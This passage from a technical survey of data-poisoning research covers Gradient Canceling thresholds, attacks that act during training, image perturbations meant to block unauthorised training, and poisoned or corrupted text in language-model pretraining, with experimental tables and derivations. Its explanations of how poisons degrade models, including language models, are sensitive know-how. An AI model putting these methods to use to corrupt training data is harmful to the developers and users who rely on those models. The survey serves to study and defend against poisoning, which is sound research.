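| 10% to 100% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
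| Total drop of the target model | 70.87 | 20.03 | 24.78 |

For the convolutional network, damage grew almost in proportion to the poison ratio up to 3%. By 10%, it had reached 81% of the target's drop, compared with 90% for logistic regression. That left little room for further damage, which can explain why both curves flatten at the end.

It cannot explain the curve for the three-layer network. At 10%, the attack had achieved only half of the target's drop, yet raising the budget tenfold, to 100%, added just 2.3 points. Raising the ratio to 248%, the level the theory gives for this target, added another 7 points. The marginal damage therefore rose again over the last increase, from 0.03 to 0.05 points per percentage point of poison.

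Any attack's damage curve must flatten somewhat, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. On CIFAR-10, the first 3% of poison can do at least 13.73 points of damage, or 4.58 points per percentage point of poison. At most 81 points of accuracy then remain, so between 3% and 100% the damage can average at most 0.84 points per percentage point, less than a fifth of the initial rate. Returns must diminish somewhere in that range, but a stronger attack could keep up a steep rate for some distance past 3%.

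### Why each target needs a minimum ratio

The minimum ratio comes from the limit on how much one poison can contribute to the gradient balance. The proof is simplest for logistic regression with two classes. An example's margin *m* is the target model's score for the example's label. The margin is positive when the model predicts that label, and it grows with the model's confidence in it. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)).

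1. For training to stop at the target, the clean and poisoned gradients have to cancel in every direction, including the direction in which all of the target's parameters grow or shrink together.
2. To measure an example's effect in that direction, multiply each component of its gradient by the corresponding parameter of the target and add the results. For an example with margin *m*, the total is −*m*/(1 + e^*m*).
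3. This number can't go below about −0.28. It reaches that minimum when *m* is 1.28, where the target model gives the label a probability of 78%. When the margin is close to zero, scaling the parameters hardly changes the score. When the margin is large, the model already fits the example so well that it has almost no gradient.
4. Let *A* be the average of this number over the clean examples, and *P* the average over the poisons. The balance requires *A* + (*k/n*) × *P* = 0.
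5. If *A* is positive, the poisons have to offset it, and *P* is at best −0.28. The attacker therefore needs a ratio *k/n* of at least *A*/0.28.

This minimum is the threshold τ. If *A* is zero or negative, τ is zero.

The limit in step 3 applies in only one direction. A clean example that the target model confidently gets wrong, with a margin of −5, contributes almost +5. Offsetting it takes about 18 poisons, even if each has the best possible margin. It therefore takes many poisons to reach a target that is confidently wrong about many clean examples.

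To see where the ratio comes from, suppose two thirds of the clean examples are positive and the inputs don't help to predict the label. Logistic regression then gives every input a 67% probability of being positive. An attacker can raise this to 80% by adding positive examples until they make up four fifths of the training set. With 30,000 clean examples, that takes 20,000 poisons, so the ratio of poisons to clean examples is 67%. The formula gives almost the same minimum number of poisons, so choosing their inputs more cleverly would barely reduce the number needed.

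With 300,000 clean examples, the attacker would need 200,000 poisons. The required number generally grows in proportion to *n* because *A* is an average over the clean data. As a developer collects more data of the same kind, *A* and the minimum ratio settle at fixed values. An attacker with a fixed number of poisons therefore eventually can no longer reach any given target whose threshold stays above zero, which is a strong form of dilution.

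Lu and colleagues tested the formula on a two-dimensional problem with 200 examples, using targets that misclassified every example. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% when the ratio was at or above τ, but not when it was lower.

### What the threshold does not rule out

The theory's limits apply only to reaching one exact target, and the CIFAR-10 attack caused most of the damage its target would have caused while far below the threshold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) nonetheless describes the theory as quantifying the fundamental limits of data poisoning.

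Two models that make identical predictions can have different thresholds. Halving all the parameters of a linear classifier halves its scores, which makes it less confident but leaves its answers unchanged. In the example with 67% positive labels, the target of 80% gives the same answer as the clean model to every input, but it requires a poison ratio of 67%, while the clean model requires no poison.

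Lu and colleagues repeated the MNIST attacks with the parameters of each target halved.

| Model | Threshold, original target | Threshold, halved target | Drop at a 3% ratio, original | Drop at a 3% ratio, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 115% | 54% | 22.97 | 44.11 |
| Three-layer network | 248% | 141% | 6.10 | 9.29 |
| Convolutional network | 98% | 42% | 9.55 | 12.03 |

For logistic regression, halving the target nearly doubled the damage at the same budget. At a ratio of 100%, the attack on the halved target lowered accuracy by 79.55 points, more than the 70.87-point drop of the target itself. A target's damage is therefore only an approximate ceiling, since retraining can produce an even worse model. Lu and colleagues didn't try halved targets on CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet, so the main curves may understate the damage Gradient Canceling can do on those datasets.

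Even when the threshold is zero, an attack may be impractical. The proof allows poisoned inputs of any size, and as the ratio shrinks, they must grow roughly in inverse proportion. Pixels have a fixed range, so an attacker limited to valid images may need a higher ratio than the theorem states.

For problems with more than two classes, the reported thresholds are also higher than those Lu and colleagues proved. A single poison can contribute more to the balance when there are more classes, so the proven minimum is about 4 times lower for ten classes and 11 times lower for 200. This makes it about 33% for the CIFAR-10 target and 10% for the TinyImageNet target, instead of the reported 129% and 108%. For neural networks, meeting the minimum is necessary but may not be enough. Lu and colleagues report the two-class thresholds because these were a better guide to what their attack could do. At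 those thresholds, Gradient Canceling came within two points of the target's damage on both data sets.

One of their own experiments confirms that the two-class figure is not a strict limit. TGDA had produced a logistic regression model on MNIST at a ratio of 100%, but they calculated the model's threshold as 233%. TGDA could not have reached the model if 233% were a true minimum. The proven formula gives about 59%, which is consistent with the result.

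### What the curves imply about dilution

At a 3% poison ratio, accuracy fell by 13.73 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.22 points on TinyImageNet, which had almost three times as many clean training images in these experiments. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the experiments also differed in the number of classes, image size, network, clean accuracy and target model. TinyImageNet also had fewer images per class, 500 compared with 3,500. Although the drops in accuracy were similar, the number of errors rose by a factor of 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on TinyImageNet.

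Data sets of similar size can lose very different amounts of accuracy to poisoning. MNIST had 42,000 clean images and CIFAR-10 had 35,000, yet at a 3% poison ratio the TGDA attack lowered accuracy by 1.11 points for the convolutional network on MNIST and by 5.54 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues concluded that MNIST is harder to poison.

Comparing equal poison counts is just as misleading. A ratio of 10% on CIFAR-10 and a ratio of 3% on TinyImageNet both mean roughly 3,000 poisons, and Gradient Canceling did 16.40 points of damage on CIFAR-10 and 13.22 on TinyImageNet. The larger clean set could have diluted the poisons, but any of the other differences could also have produced this gap. An experiment that isolates the effect of size would vary only the number of clean images, as the one with the digits 1 and 7 did for older attacks. Nobody appears to have run one with TGDA,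 or with Gradient Canceling and a new target for each size.

If we assume that damage depends only on the poison ratio, the damage curves give a rough estimate of how much extra clean data helps. Suppose an attacker has 3,500 poisons and the developer has 35,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The ratio is 10% and the expected accuracy drop is 16.40 points. If the developer collects about 117,000 clean images, more than three times as many, the ratio falls to 3% and the expected drop to 13.73 points, a reduction of only about a sixth.

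Adding clean data helps much more when there are fewer poisons. For the convolutional network on MNIST, reducing the poison ratio from 3% to 0.8% takes 3.75 times as many clean images and cuts the damage by a factor of 3.4, from 9.55 points to 2.77. Adding clean data would therefore reduce the damage slowly when the poison budget is large, where the damage curve is flat, and almost in proportion to the amount of clean data when the budget is small. If larger training sets are also harder to damage at the same ratio, as the results for 1s and 7s suggest, clean data would help more in both cases.

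### Valid pixels and the Sever filter

The strongest Gradient Canceling results on MNIST come from poisons with pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to the range of the clean data, the damage fell by roughly half. They also tested Sever, a filter that removes the training examples whose gradients stand out most. They set it to remove as many examples as the attacker had added, which in effect assumes that the developer knows the poison budget.

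The table gives accuracy drops for the convolutional network on MNIST.

| Poison ratio | No limits on pixels | The same, after Sever | Clipped pixels | The same, after Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |
| 100% | 23.80 | 21.05 | 13.32 | 12.51 |

Sever removed 42% of the damage from unclipped poisons at a 3% ratio but only 12% at a 100% ratio. A few poisons can offset the gradient of a large clean set only if each has an unusually large gradient, which makes them easy to find. When there are as many poisons as clean images, each poison's gradient can be more ordinary. Lu and colleagues likewise found in a linear regression experiment that poisons moved closer to the clean data as their number grew. Such filters therefore work best at small ratios, where dilution is also most effective.

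The CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet results have no clipped counterparts. If clipping had the same effect there, the damage of 13.73 points at a 3% ratio would fall to about 7 or 8. TGDA's poisons for neural networks were close to ordinary images, and Sever reduced their damage on MNIST only slightly, from 1.11 to 0.98 points for the convolutional network.

Deep Partition Aggregation is a defence that splits the training set into parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. With 1,200 parts, it lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy by 3.6 points, more than the 2.77 points lost to the attack at a poisoning ratio of 0.8% without a defence.

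Lu and colleagues also tried replacing randomly chosen clean images with poisons instead of adding them. At 3%, this raised the damage to the convolutional network only from 9.55 to 9.62 points.

### Poisoning through the whole training run

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. Their attacker replaces a small share of the training images and does not see the test set. They report that the best previous attack, Gradient Canceling, only reduced accuracy to 91%.

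That is a loss of one point, compared with the 13.73 points that Lu and colleagues reported for a ratio of 3%. The network and the training method differed, and the budget or the limits on pixel values may have differed too. Replacement is unlikely to be the cause, given how little it mattered on MNIST. The damage from Gradient Canceling seems to depend heavily on the setting, and the main curves may not apply to other networks trained on the same images.

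The new attack calculates how each pixel of a poisoned image affects the final model through every step of training. The back-gradient attack did this for only a few dozen steps. Engstrom and colleagues store a few intermediate versions of the model and repeat parts of the training to recover the others, so they can calculate the effect exactly for thousands of steps and for models with billions of parameters.

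Exact gradients were not enough, because with ordinary training a tiny change to the data could change the result erratically, and the gradients were often infinite. Engstrom and colleagues modified the training, for example by using wider networks and scaling down their outputs, so that the final model would respond more smoothly to changes in the data. These modifications reduced accuracy only slightly, but they may have made the network easier to poison than one trained in the usual way.

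### An attacker who responds during training

TGDA and Gradient Canceling both create all their poisons before training starts. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the attacker much more access. At every step, the attacker sees the model's current parameters and adds new poisons to the batch. The attacker doesn't see the clean images in the batch but has a separate set of similar ones.

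At each step, the attacker works out a gradient that would harm the model and then searches for images that would produce it. This reverses a technique from privacy research, in which an attacker reconstructs private training images from their gradients. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values and the network in the experiment had 1.6 million parameters.

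When poisons made up 1% of each batch, three of four training runs with plain stochastic gradient descent diverged, and accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. All the poisons had valid pixel values. The network was small and reached only about 65% accuracy without poisons, but the result shows that a low poison fraction does not protect a neural network from complete failure if the attacker can respond during training.

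The same attack only slowed training with Adam, a common method that rescales each parameter update and so prevents very large steps. At a poison fraction of 1%, the best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. At 20%, it fell to 62.1%, and the network took 22 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy instead of 4. When the attacker could submit harmful gradients directly, 1% was enough to reduce the Adam-trained network to random guessing as well, so the need to use real images limits the attacker. Stopping training early also reduced the damage.

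The 1% figure is not comparable to the budgets of the other attacks, because their poisons stay in the training set and are reused on every pass, while this attack adds new ones to each batch. Over the 50 passes of a full run, 1% of every batch adds up to about half as many different poisons as there are clean images. The attacker also needs continuous access to the model. Bouaziz and colleagues call these assumptions impractical for now, and intended the experiment as a test of the worst case.

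In this setting, if the attacker keeps the same share of each batch, a larger clean set does not dilute the poison at any step, and it gives the attacker more steps in which to act. If the attacker can supply only a fixed number of poisons, the outcome depends on when they arrive. A short burst might be enough to make training diverge, but the experiments did not test this.

None of these attacks has been tried on a data set as large as ImageNet. Lu and colleagues thought in 2022 that this would take too much computation, and Bouaziz and colleagues say they did not test larger models and data sets because of the computation needed to make the poisons. Engstrom and colleagues partly solved this problem and used their method to select pretraining data for a model of images and text, but they tested the poisoning attack on CIFAR-10. The largest training set in these poisoning experiments is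 TinyImageNet, with 100,000 images.

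## Perturbed image sets mixed with clean images

In the Gradient Canceling attack, the first few per cent of poison did most of the damage. Another family of methods, by contrast, makes faint changes to every training image. These methods bring accuracy close to chance, but most of the effect disappears if even a tenth of the images stay clean. A model trained on the mixture then usually does about as well as one trained on the clean images alone.

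These methods mostly aim to protect pictures from unauthorised training. They change each pixel slightly, usually by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and leave the label correct. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, choose changes that minimise the training loss, so a network can predict the label from the added pattern without learning what the picture shows. Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, alter images until a trained network mistakes them for another class, but keep the original labels. Ordinary test images lack these patterns, so the network fails on them. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, trained a network on patterns of their own design and then added the patterns at random to clean test images. The network gave the label that went with the pattern 96% of the time, whatever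 the picture showed.

### Leaving part of CIFAR-10 clean

The mixing experiments replace clean images with perturbed ones and keep the total number of images fixed, so the percentages are poison fractions and the results need a clean-subset baseline, a model trained only on the untouched images. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with one perturbation pattern per class.

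| Share of images perturbed | Mixed training set | Clean images alone | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.24% | 93.75% | +0.49 |
| 40% | 92.99% | 92.56% | +0.43 |
| 60% | 91.10% | 89.77% | +1.33 |
| 80% | 87.23% | 84.30% | +2.93 |
| 100% | 16.42% | no clean images | – |

With 80% of the images perturbed, the training set had 40,000 perturbed images and 10,000 clean ones. A model trained on clean versions of all 50,000 scores about 95%, so the total accuracy drop was about 7.8 points. Training on the 10,000 clean images alone lowered accuracy by about 10.7 points, and adding the perturbed images recovered 2.9 of those points. The perturbed images therefore did not harm the model and may even have helped slightly, so finding and deleting all 40,000 would not have improved accuracy. When each image had its own pattern, the mixed model scored 86.85% at the same share, which supports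 the same conclusion.

Fowl and colleagues tested perturbed shares of 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet they found a small amount of active harm. With half the images perturbed, the mixed model scored 61.20%, while the clean half alone gave 62.79%. Liu and colleagues later ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

| Share of images perturbed | Mixed training set | Clean images alone |
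|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.41% | 91.25% |
| 50% | 89.79% | 88.12% |
| 80% | 83.92% | 80.49% |
| 90% | 80.40% | 71.08% |
| 100% | 19.11% | no clean images |

When 90% of the images were perturbed and the other 5,000 were clean, the perturbed images raised accuracy by more than 9 points. The same attack was almost completely effective when it perturbed the whole data set.

### Newer methods

Liu and colleagues compared eight methods, including their own, at every perturbed share from 10% to 90%. For each method, they also reported a separate set of runs on clean images only. The table gives the range of accuracies across the eight methods and across five of the clean-only runs.

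| Share of images perturbed | Mixed, eight methods | Clean images alone, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5–93.0% | 90.8–92.0% |
| 20% | 91.2–92.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| 50% | 88.7–90.6% | 81.9–88.6% |
| 80% | 79.8–85.7% | 79.0–81.3% |
| 90% | 70.4–82.5% | 68.8–71.1% |
| 100% | 8.9–30.2% | no clean images |

The clean-only runs differed by almost 7 points at 50%, although they were all meant to measure the same thing. A difference of a point or two between single runs, like the harm on ImageNet, is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

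The mixed models' lead may also come partly from longer training. In another comparison, Liu and colleagues repeated the clean images until the clean-only set was as large as the mixed one. With 40% of the images clean, the clean-only model scored 88.56%, and adding perturbed images brought negligible benefit. The five clean-only runs had scored 84.0% to 87.7% at that share, perhaps because they did not repeat any images.

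*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on CIFAR-10 and found similar curves. Several of its figures match those of Huang and colleagues to the second decimal place, so it is not a fully independent check. Adding perturbed images lowered accuracy by at most about 1 point compared with training on the clean images alone. This largest drop came when 70% of the images were perturbed, with accuracy falling from 86.44% to 85.38% under the paper's own method. When every image was perturbed, that method lowered accuracy to 9.41%.

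The pattern also holds for other kinds of training. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that accuracy rose sharply for every training algorithm tested when any of the data was clean.

### Why the curve is flat and then steep

If perturbed images add almost nothing to training, a network trained on a mixed set should be about as accurate as one trained on only the clean images in that set. In the five clean-only runs, average accuracy was about 91% with 45,000 images, 87% with 25,000, 80% with 10,000 and 70% with 5,000. Raising the perturbed share from 10% to 50% removes 20,000 clean images, and accuracy in the clean-only runs falls by about 4 points over that range. Raising it from 80% to 90% removes only 5,000, but that is half of the remaining clean images, and accuracy falls by 10 points. Raising it from 90% to 100% removes the final 5,000, so the network has only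 the perturbation patterns to learn from.

This still leaves the question of why the patterns don't distract the network from the clean images. A clean image has no pattern, so the network can't use one to predict its label. The loss on clean images therefore stays high until the network learns what they show. Liu and colleagues describe the process with a short calculation, in which α is the perturbed share:

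1. The gradient for the whole training set is α times the average gradient of the perturbed images plus (1 − α) times that of the clean ones.
2. A small training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The first part of the gradient changes the loss on the clean images only if it points partly along, or partly against, the clean gradient.
3. If the two gradients are at right angles, the first part has no effect. The clean loss then falls just as it would in training on clean images alone, but with each step scaled down by a factor of 1 − α.

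When 80% of the images are perturbed, each training step makes a fifth of the usual progress on the clean images. However, a pass through all 50,000 images has five times as many steps as a pass through only the 10,000 clean ones, so the progress per pass is about the same. Gradient Canceling works differently because its poisons' gradients directly oppose those of the clean images.

Liu and colleagues tested the assumption of right angles by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradients of clean images and those of their perturbed versions. Before training, it was between 0.62 and 0.73. In the first few passes it came close to 1 for several methods, but by the tenth pass it was within 0.1 of zero for all eight. The assumption is therefore wrong early in training, when the perturbed images mostly push the parameters in a useful direction. That could explain some of the small gains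 from adding them. The networks they measured were trained only on perturbed images, so the angles may differ in a mixed set.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) proves that perturbing only some of the images can still raise the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a given data distribution. But a higher Bayes error on the mixed data need not mean a large loss of accuracy on clean test images. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, the perturbed images caused little or no loss beyond that from having fewer clean images.

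### The same percentage of a larger data set

How well a network learns depends on the number of clean images, not their percentage. Perturbing 80% of 50,000 images leaves 10,000 clean ones, while perturbing 80% of 500,000 leaves 100,000, twice as many as in the whole CIFAR-10 training set. None of these experiments enlarged the data set while keeping the perturbed share fixed, but the learning curve gives a rough idea of the effect.

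In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the error was about 5% with 50,000 clean images and 15.7% with 10,000. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 1% with 500,000 clean images and 3% with 100,000. Losing 80% of the clean images to perturbation would then raise the error by about 2 points in the larger set, compared with nearly 11 points in the smaller one. The error would also start to rise steeply only when the perturbed share was closer to 100%. To leave only 5,000 clean images, someone would have to perturb 90% of the smaller set but 99% of the larger one.

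A fixed fraction of perturbed images acts like a fixed fraction of missing data, which matters less as the data set grows, so it does not create the error floor that learning theory predicts for worst-case poison. Adding perturbed images without removing any clean ones should do almost no damage.

### Protecting one's own pictures

The protection someone gets from perturbing pictures before posting them depends on how much clean data of the same kind the trainer has. Suppose a photographer posts 1,000 perturbed pictures of dogs. A company that also has 100,000 ordinary dog pictures can train a good dog classifier without the photographer's. The perturbation may keep the photographer's pictures from contributing much to the model, but it won't prevent the company from building it or make it noticeably worse.

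Whether this counts as success depends on the goal. Liu and colleagues prefer to define unlearnability as preventing a model from extracting useful features from the protected data. By that standard, a model trained on 70% perturbed and 30% clean images should perform as though it had only the clean 30%, so a curve matching the clean-subset baseline is the intended result. Other researchers want the lowest possible accuracy, which partial perturbation mostly fails to achieve.

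However, a person's own images may be nearly all the data about that person. A face recogniser can learn about faces in general from millions of other people, but it has to learn to identify a particular person from pictures of that person, much as with any other rare subject. The relevant figure is therefore the share of that person's pictures that are perturbed, which can be close to 100% even when perturbed pictures are a negligible share of the whole data set.

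Experiments on single classes support this. Cai and colleagues perturbed all the bird images in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the training set, and left the other nine classes clean. Accuracy on birds fell to nearly 0%, which would lower overall accuracy by about 9 points, while the other classes were largely unaffected. But deleting the bird images would also have left the network unable to recognise birds, so the perturbed images did little more harm than leaving them out would have. When the same share of perturbed images was spread over all the classes, accuracy was 94.79%, slightly higher than with the clean images alone.

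Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on faces, perturbing the training photographs of 50 people. The trained network recognised those people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. However, face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, still worked. A network can learn to compare faces by training on other people's clean photographs, so someone with a photograph of a protected person may still be able to find matches. The test doesn't show how many clean photographs of one person, such as old posts or pictures taken by friends, would undo the protection.

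Even when every image is perturbed, the damage depends on how the trainer uses the images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With every image perturbed, the network reached 61.82% accuracy under the method of Huang and colleagues and 82.72% under another older method, compared with 84.10% on clean data. The network already had useful visual features, so it relied less on the perturbations.

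Simple filtering can weaken the patterns too. Cai and colleagues removed the finest detail from the training images and compared mixed sets with clean ones that had gone through the same filter. When 90% of the images were perturbed, training on the clean images alone gave 75.49% accuracy. Adding the images perturbed by one of five earlier methods raised accuracy to between 83.28% and 85.78%, so the perturbations no longer kept those images from being useful for training.

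Newer methods fix some of these weaknesses. With every image perturbed, Cai and colleagues' method kept accuracy at 10.13% after filtering, and Li and colleagues' method held the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40%. Clean data still weakens both methods. When Li and colleagues left 10% of the images clean, accuracy rose from 14.40% to 71.88%, above the 67.57% from training on the clean images alone.

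## Corrupted text in language-model pretraining

Perturbed images did most of their damage by replacing clean ones, and corrupted text has a similar effect on language models. Much of the damage in experiments so far is roughly what would result from training on a smaller amount of clean text. The corrupted text also does some harm of its own, and enough random text can make a training run fail completely.

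A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or word fragments. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of general text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Many papers report the loss itself, in units called nats. When the loss rises by 0.01 nats, perplexity rises by about 1%.

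### Gibberish and French in the training data

Halder and colleagues trained models of five sizes on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The architecture follows OLMo, an openly published family of language models.

| Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 135 million | 8.7 billion |
| 388 million | 12.8 billion |
| 490 million | 13.9 billion |
| 774 million | 16.5 billion |
| 1,287 million | 39.9 billion |

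Each poisoned passage was a short chat in which the user's message contained an unusual character repeated ten times. The assistant replied with random characters in one version of the attack and with a French translation of the start of an English document in the other. The researchers inserted these chats at random between clean documents until the poison reached a chosen share of the tokens. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do because they wanted to measure overall damage.

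They compared each poisoned model with its matched clean one on clean text that neither had seen. With ε for the poison fraction and Δ for the relative rise in perplexity, the results approximately fit the power law introduced earlier:

Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

The exponent *a* was not a whole number, and both *a* and *C* varied. At the end of training, both were higher for larger models. A larger model can therefore suffer more than a small one at high poison fractions and less at low ones. In a hypothetical example, a small model follows Δ = 0.5 × ε^0.8 and a large one follows Δ = ε^1.1. At a poison fraction of 30%, perplexity rises by 19% for the small model and 27% for the large one. At 1%, it rises by 1.3% for the small model and 0.6% for the large one.

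The exponent also changed during training. It started near 1, then fell towards zero in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones.

These experiments can't separate the effect of model size from that of data, because the larger models also trained on more tokens. The largest trained on about twice as many tokens as it would have under the formula used for the others. The poison was also not designed to raise perplexity on clean text, so a better attack might do more damage with the same number of tokens.

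### Why a smooth loss gives a quadratic law

A fractional exponent is surprising because, by the theorem of Halder and colleagues described earlier, damage should normally grow with the square of the poison fraction. With a single parameter, the clean loss rises by about ε²*g*²/(2*h*), where *g* is the poison's gradient at the clean minimum and *h* is the curvature there. With many parameters, each principal direction *i* has its own curvature *h*ᵢ and its own component *g*ᵢ of the poison's gradient, and the rises add up:

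rise in clean loss ≈ (ε²/2) × the sum of *g*ᵢ²/*h*ᵢ

When the rise in loss is small, the relative increase in perplexity is almost equal to it, so Δ follows the same law. The formula assumes that the test and training losses have the same curvature, but a different curvature would change only the constant.

The flattest directions matter most in this sum. The same poison gradient does 100 times as much damage in a direction with 1/100 of the curvature. If a direction has no curvature, the clean loss cannot pull the parameters back and the formula fails.

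A model that predicts a single word illustrates both cases. Suppose clean text continues a certain phrase with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time, while poisoned text always continues it with "coffee". A perfectly trained model learns the mixture, so at a poison fraction of 10% it gives "coffee" a probability of 55%. If clean text instead always continues the phrase with "tea", the model gives "tea" a probability of only 90%.

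| Poison fraction | Rise in clean loss, evenly split continuation | Rise in clean loss, certain continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00005 nats | 0.010 nats |
| 10% | 0.005 nats | 0.105 nats |

Increasing the amount of poison tenfold increases the damage 100-fold when the continuation is evenly split, but only about tenfold when it is certain. When the continuation is certain, the model can always lower the clean loss a little by becoming more confident, so the loss has no minimum for the proof to start from. Damage can therefore grow linearly with the amount of poison even when the loss is smooth and training is perfect.

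The quadratic law describes how damage changes for one task and one kind of poison as the poison fraction shrinks. The linear floor that Kearns and Li proved is a worst-case bound on errors, in which the task can change with the attacker's budget. In the example used to explain the floor, the contested input made up 10% of the clean data. A learner that chooses the rule with the fewest disagreements makes no errors there until the poison ratio reaches 10%, when its error can jump to 10%. If the contested input is rarer, the jump is smaller and happens at a lower poison ratio. The linear floor combines these jumps across tasks, so it does not describe the damage curve of any one task.

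### What breaks the quadratic law

Real pretraining stops before the loss reaches its minimum, which adds the linear term mentioned earlier. Halder and colleagues' experimental design adds another linear effect. They fixed the total number of tokens, so a poison fraction of 5% also means 5% fewer clean tokens. If the loss is still falling, the missing tokens raise it roughly in proportion to ε, even if the poison itself is harmless. This could help explain why the exponent starts near 1, when the loss is falling fastest. A baseline trained on only the clean subset would measure this effect, but Halder and colleagues compared the poisoned models only with clean ones trained on the full number of tokens.

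A sum of linear and quadratic damage can look like a fractional power law. If damage is Δ = ε + 10ε², where ε is the poison fraction, it rises from 0.011 at ε = 1% to 0.2 at ε = 10%. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 1.26. A fractional exponent fitted over a limited range is therefore weak evidence for a more exotic mechanism.

Halder and colleagues nevertheless argue that the larger models need one, and they propose the same combination of extreme examples and a cut-off as in their regression model. In that model, the probability that an example's size exceeds *u* falls as *u*^(−*q*). A cut-off at τ limits what any one example can contribute. When data are plentiful, the exponent follows from a trade-off:

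1. The cut-off discards part of the useful signal in the extreme clean examples. This error shrinks as τ^(−(*q* − 1)).
2. The poisons push as hard as the cut-off allows, which adds an error proportional to ετ.
3. A higher cut-off reduces the error from lost signal but increases the error from poison. Their sum is smallest when they are about equal, at a τ proportional to ε^(−1/*q*).
4. Each error is then proportional to ε^(1 − 1/*q*). The loss grows with the square of the error, so the damage is proportional to ε^(2 − 2/*q*).

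When data are scarce, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) instead. At *q* = 2, it is 1 with plentiful data and 1/2 with scarce data, and simulations matched both values. With scarce data, each feature appears in only a few clean examples, so a single poison can badly distort what the model learns about it. The full damage then falls on a small share of the features. With plentiful data, every feature appears in some poisons but also in many clean examples, which dilute the poisons' influence.

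Halder and colleagues apply this to language models by treating training time as the cut-off. In their approximation, after training for a time *T*, the model has moved a fraction 1 − e^(−*hT*) of the way to its final value in a direction with curvature *h*. That fraction is 95% where *hT* = 3 but only 10% where *hT* = 0.1. With longer training, the model also learns in flatter directions, where more is left to learn but poison has the most influence. The researchers measured the curvature of a 168-million-parameter model after 3 billion tokens and found the large number of nearly flat directions that the theory requires.

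Halder and colleagues' theory does not fully match how they ran their experiments. For any single training time, their formula for damage is a sum of terms in the poison fraction ε and ε², so the exponent (the slope on logarithmic axes) can't be below 1. The exponents measured for the smaller models were below 1. The theory allows such values only if each poison fraction is evaluated at a different training time, but the experiments compared all fractions at the same training time. A simpler explanation might be that damage levels off at high poison fractions. Halder and colleagues describe the theory as a plausible mechanism that rests on several untested assumptions.

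### What the exponent means for dilution

If the number of poisoned tokens stays fixed and is small compared with the clean text, using ten times as much clean text cuts the poison fraction to about a tenth. The power law then predicts that damage falls by a factor of 10^*a*.

| Exponent *a* | Reduction in damage from ten times more clean text |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 32-fold |
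| 2 | 100-fold |

If the poison fraction stays constant instead, the law predicts no reduction unless *C* or *a* changes.

The prediction for a fixed count also assumes that *C* and *a* stay the same as the training set grows. Developers with more text usually train larger models for longer, and in these experiments both *C* and *a* changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues warn that the exponent may change at very small poison fractions. In their theory, extremely rare poison behaves as it does when data is scarce, where the exponent is usually lower. Extrapolating from a poison fraction of a few per cent to one in a million could therefore greatly overstate how much clean text helps.

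### Corrupted samples as missing data

*Scaling Laws Revisited* measures the effect of training set size more directly, because the model stays the same while the amount of text changes a hundredfold. It adds data quality to a standard formula for a language model's loss:

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*D*^β × *Q*^γ) + *E*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the loss that remains no matter how large the model and training set are, and *Q* is the share of samples without added noise. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments.

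The researchers trained a small eight-layer model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4. They corrupted between 0% and 50% of the samples by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. When half of the samples were corrupted (*Q* = 0.5), a quarter of all tokens were random. They repeated each combination three times and tested every model on clean text. In a parallel experiment on English-to-German translation, they blanked out half the tokens in the corrupted samples.

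Setting the data term equal to that of a clean set gives the effective size of the corrupted one:

effective size = *D* × *Q*^(γ/β)

For next-token prediction, the fitted values are β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401, so the effective size is almost equal to *D* × *Q*. A training set with half its samples corrupted is about as useful as its clean half alone. For translation, β = 0.250 and γ = 0.173. A half-corrupted set is then about as useful as a clean set 62% of its size, so the model still learned something from the blanked-out sentence pairs.

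*Scaling Laws Revisited* interprets values of γ below 1 as a sign that models are more robust than learning theory suggests. But the theoretical exponents it cites, 1 for random measurement noise and about 2 for random label flips, apply to the effective size, not the loss. They should be compared with γ/β, which is 1.0 for next-token prediction and 0.7 for translation. Only the translation value is clearly lower than both theoretical exponents.

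The table gives the average rise in next-token test loss, in nats. The last column gives the rise that the fitted law predicts if half the samples are missing instead of corrupted.

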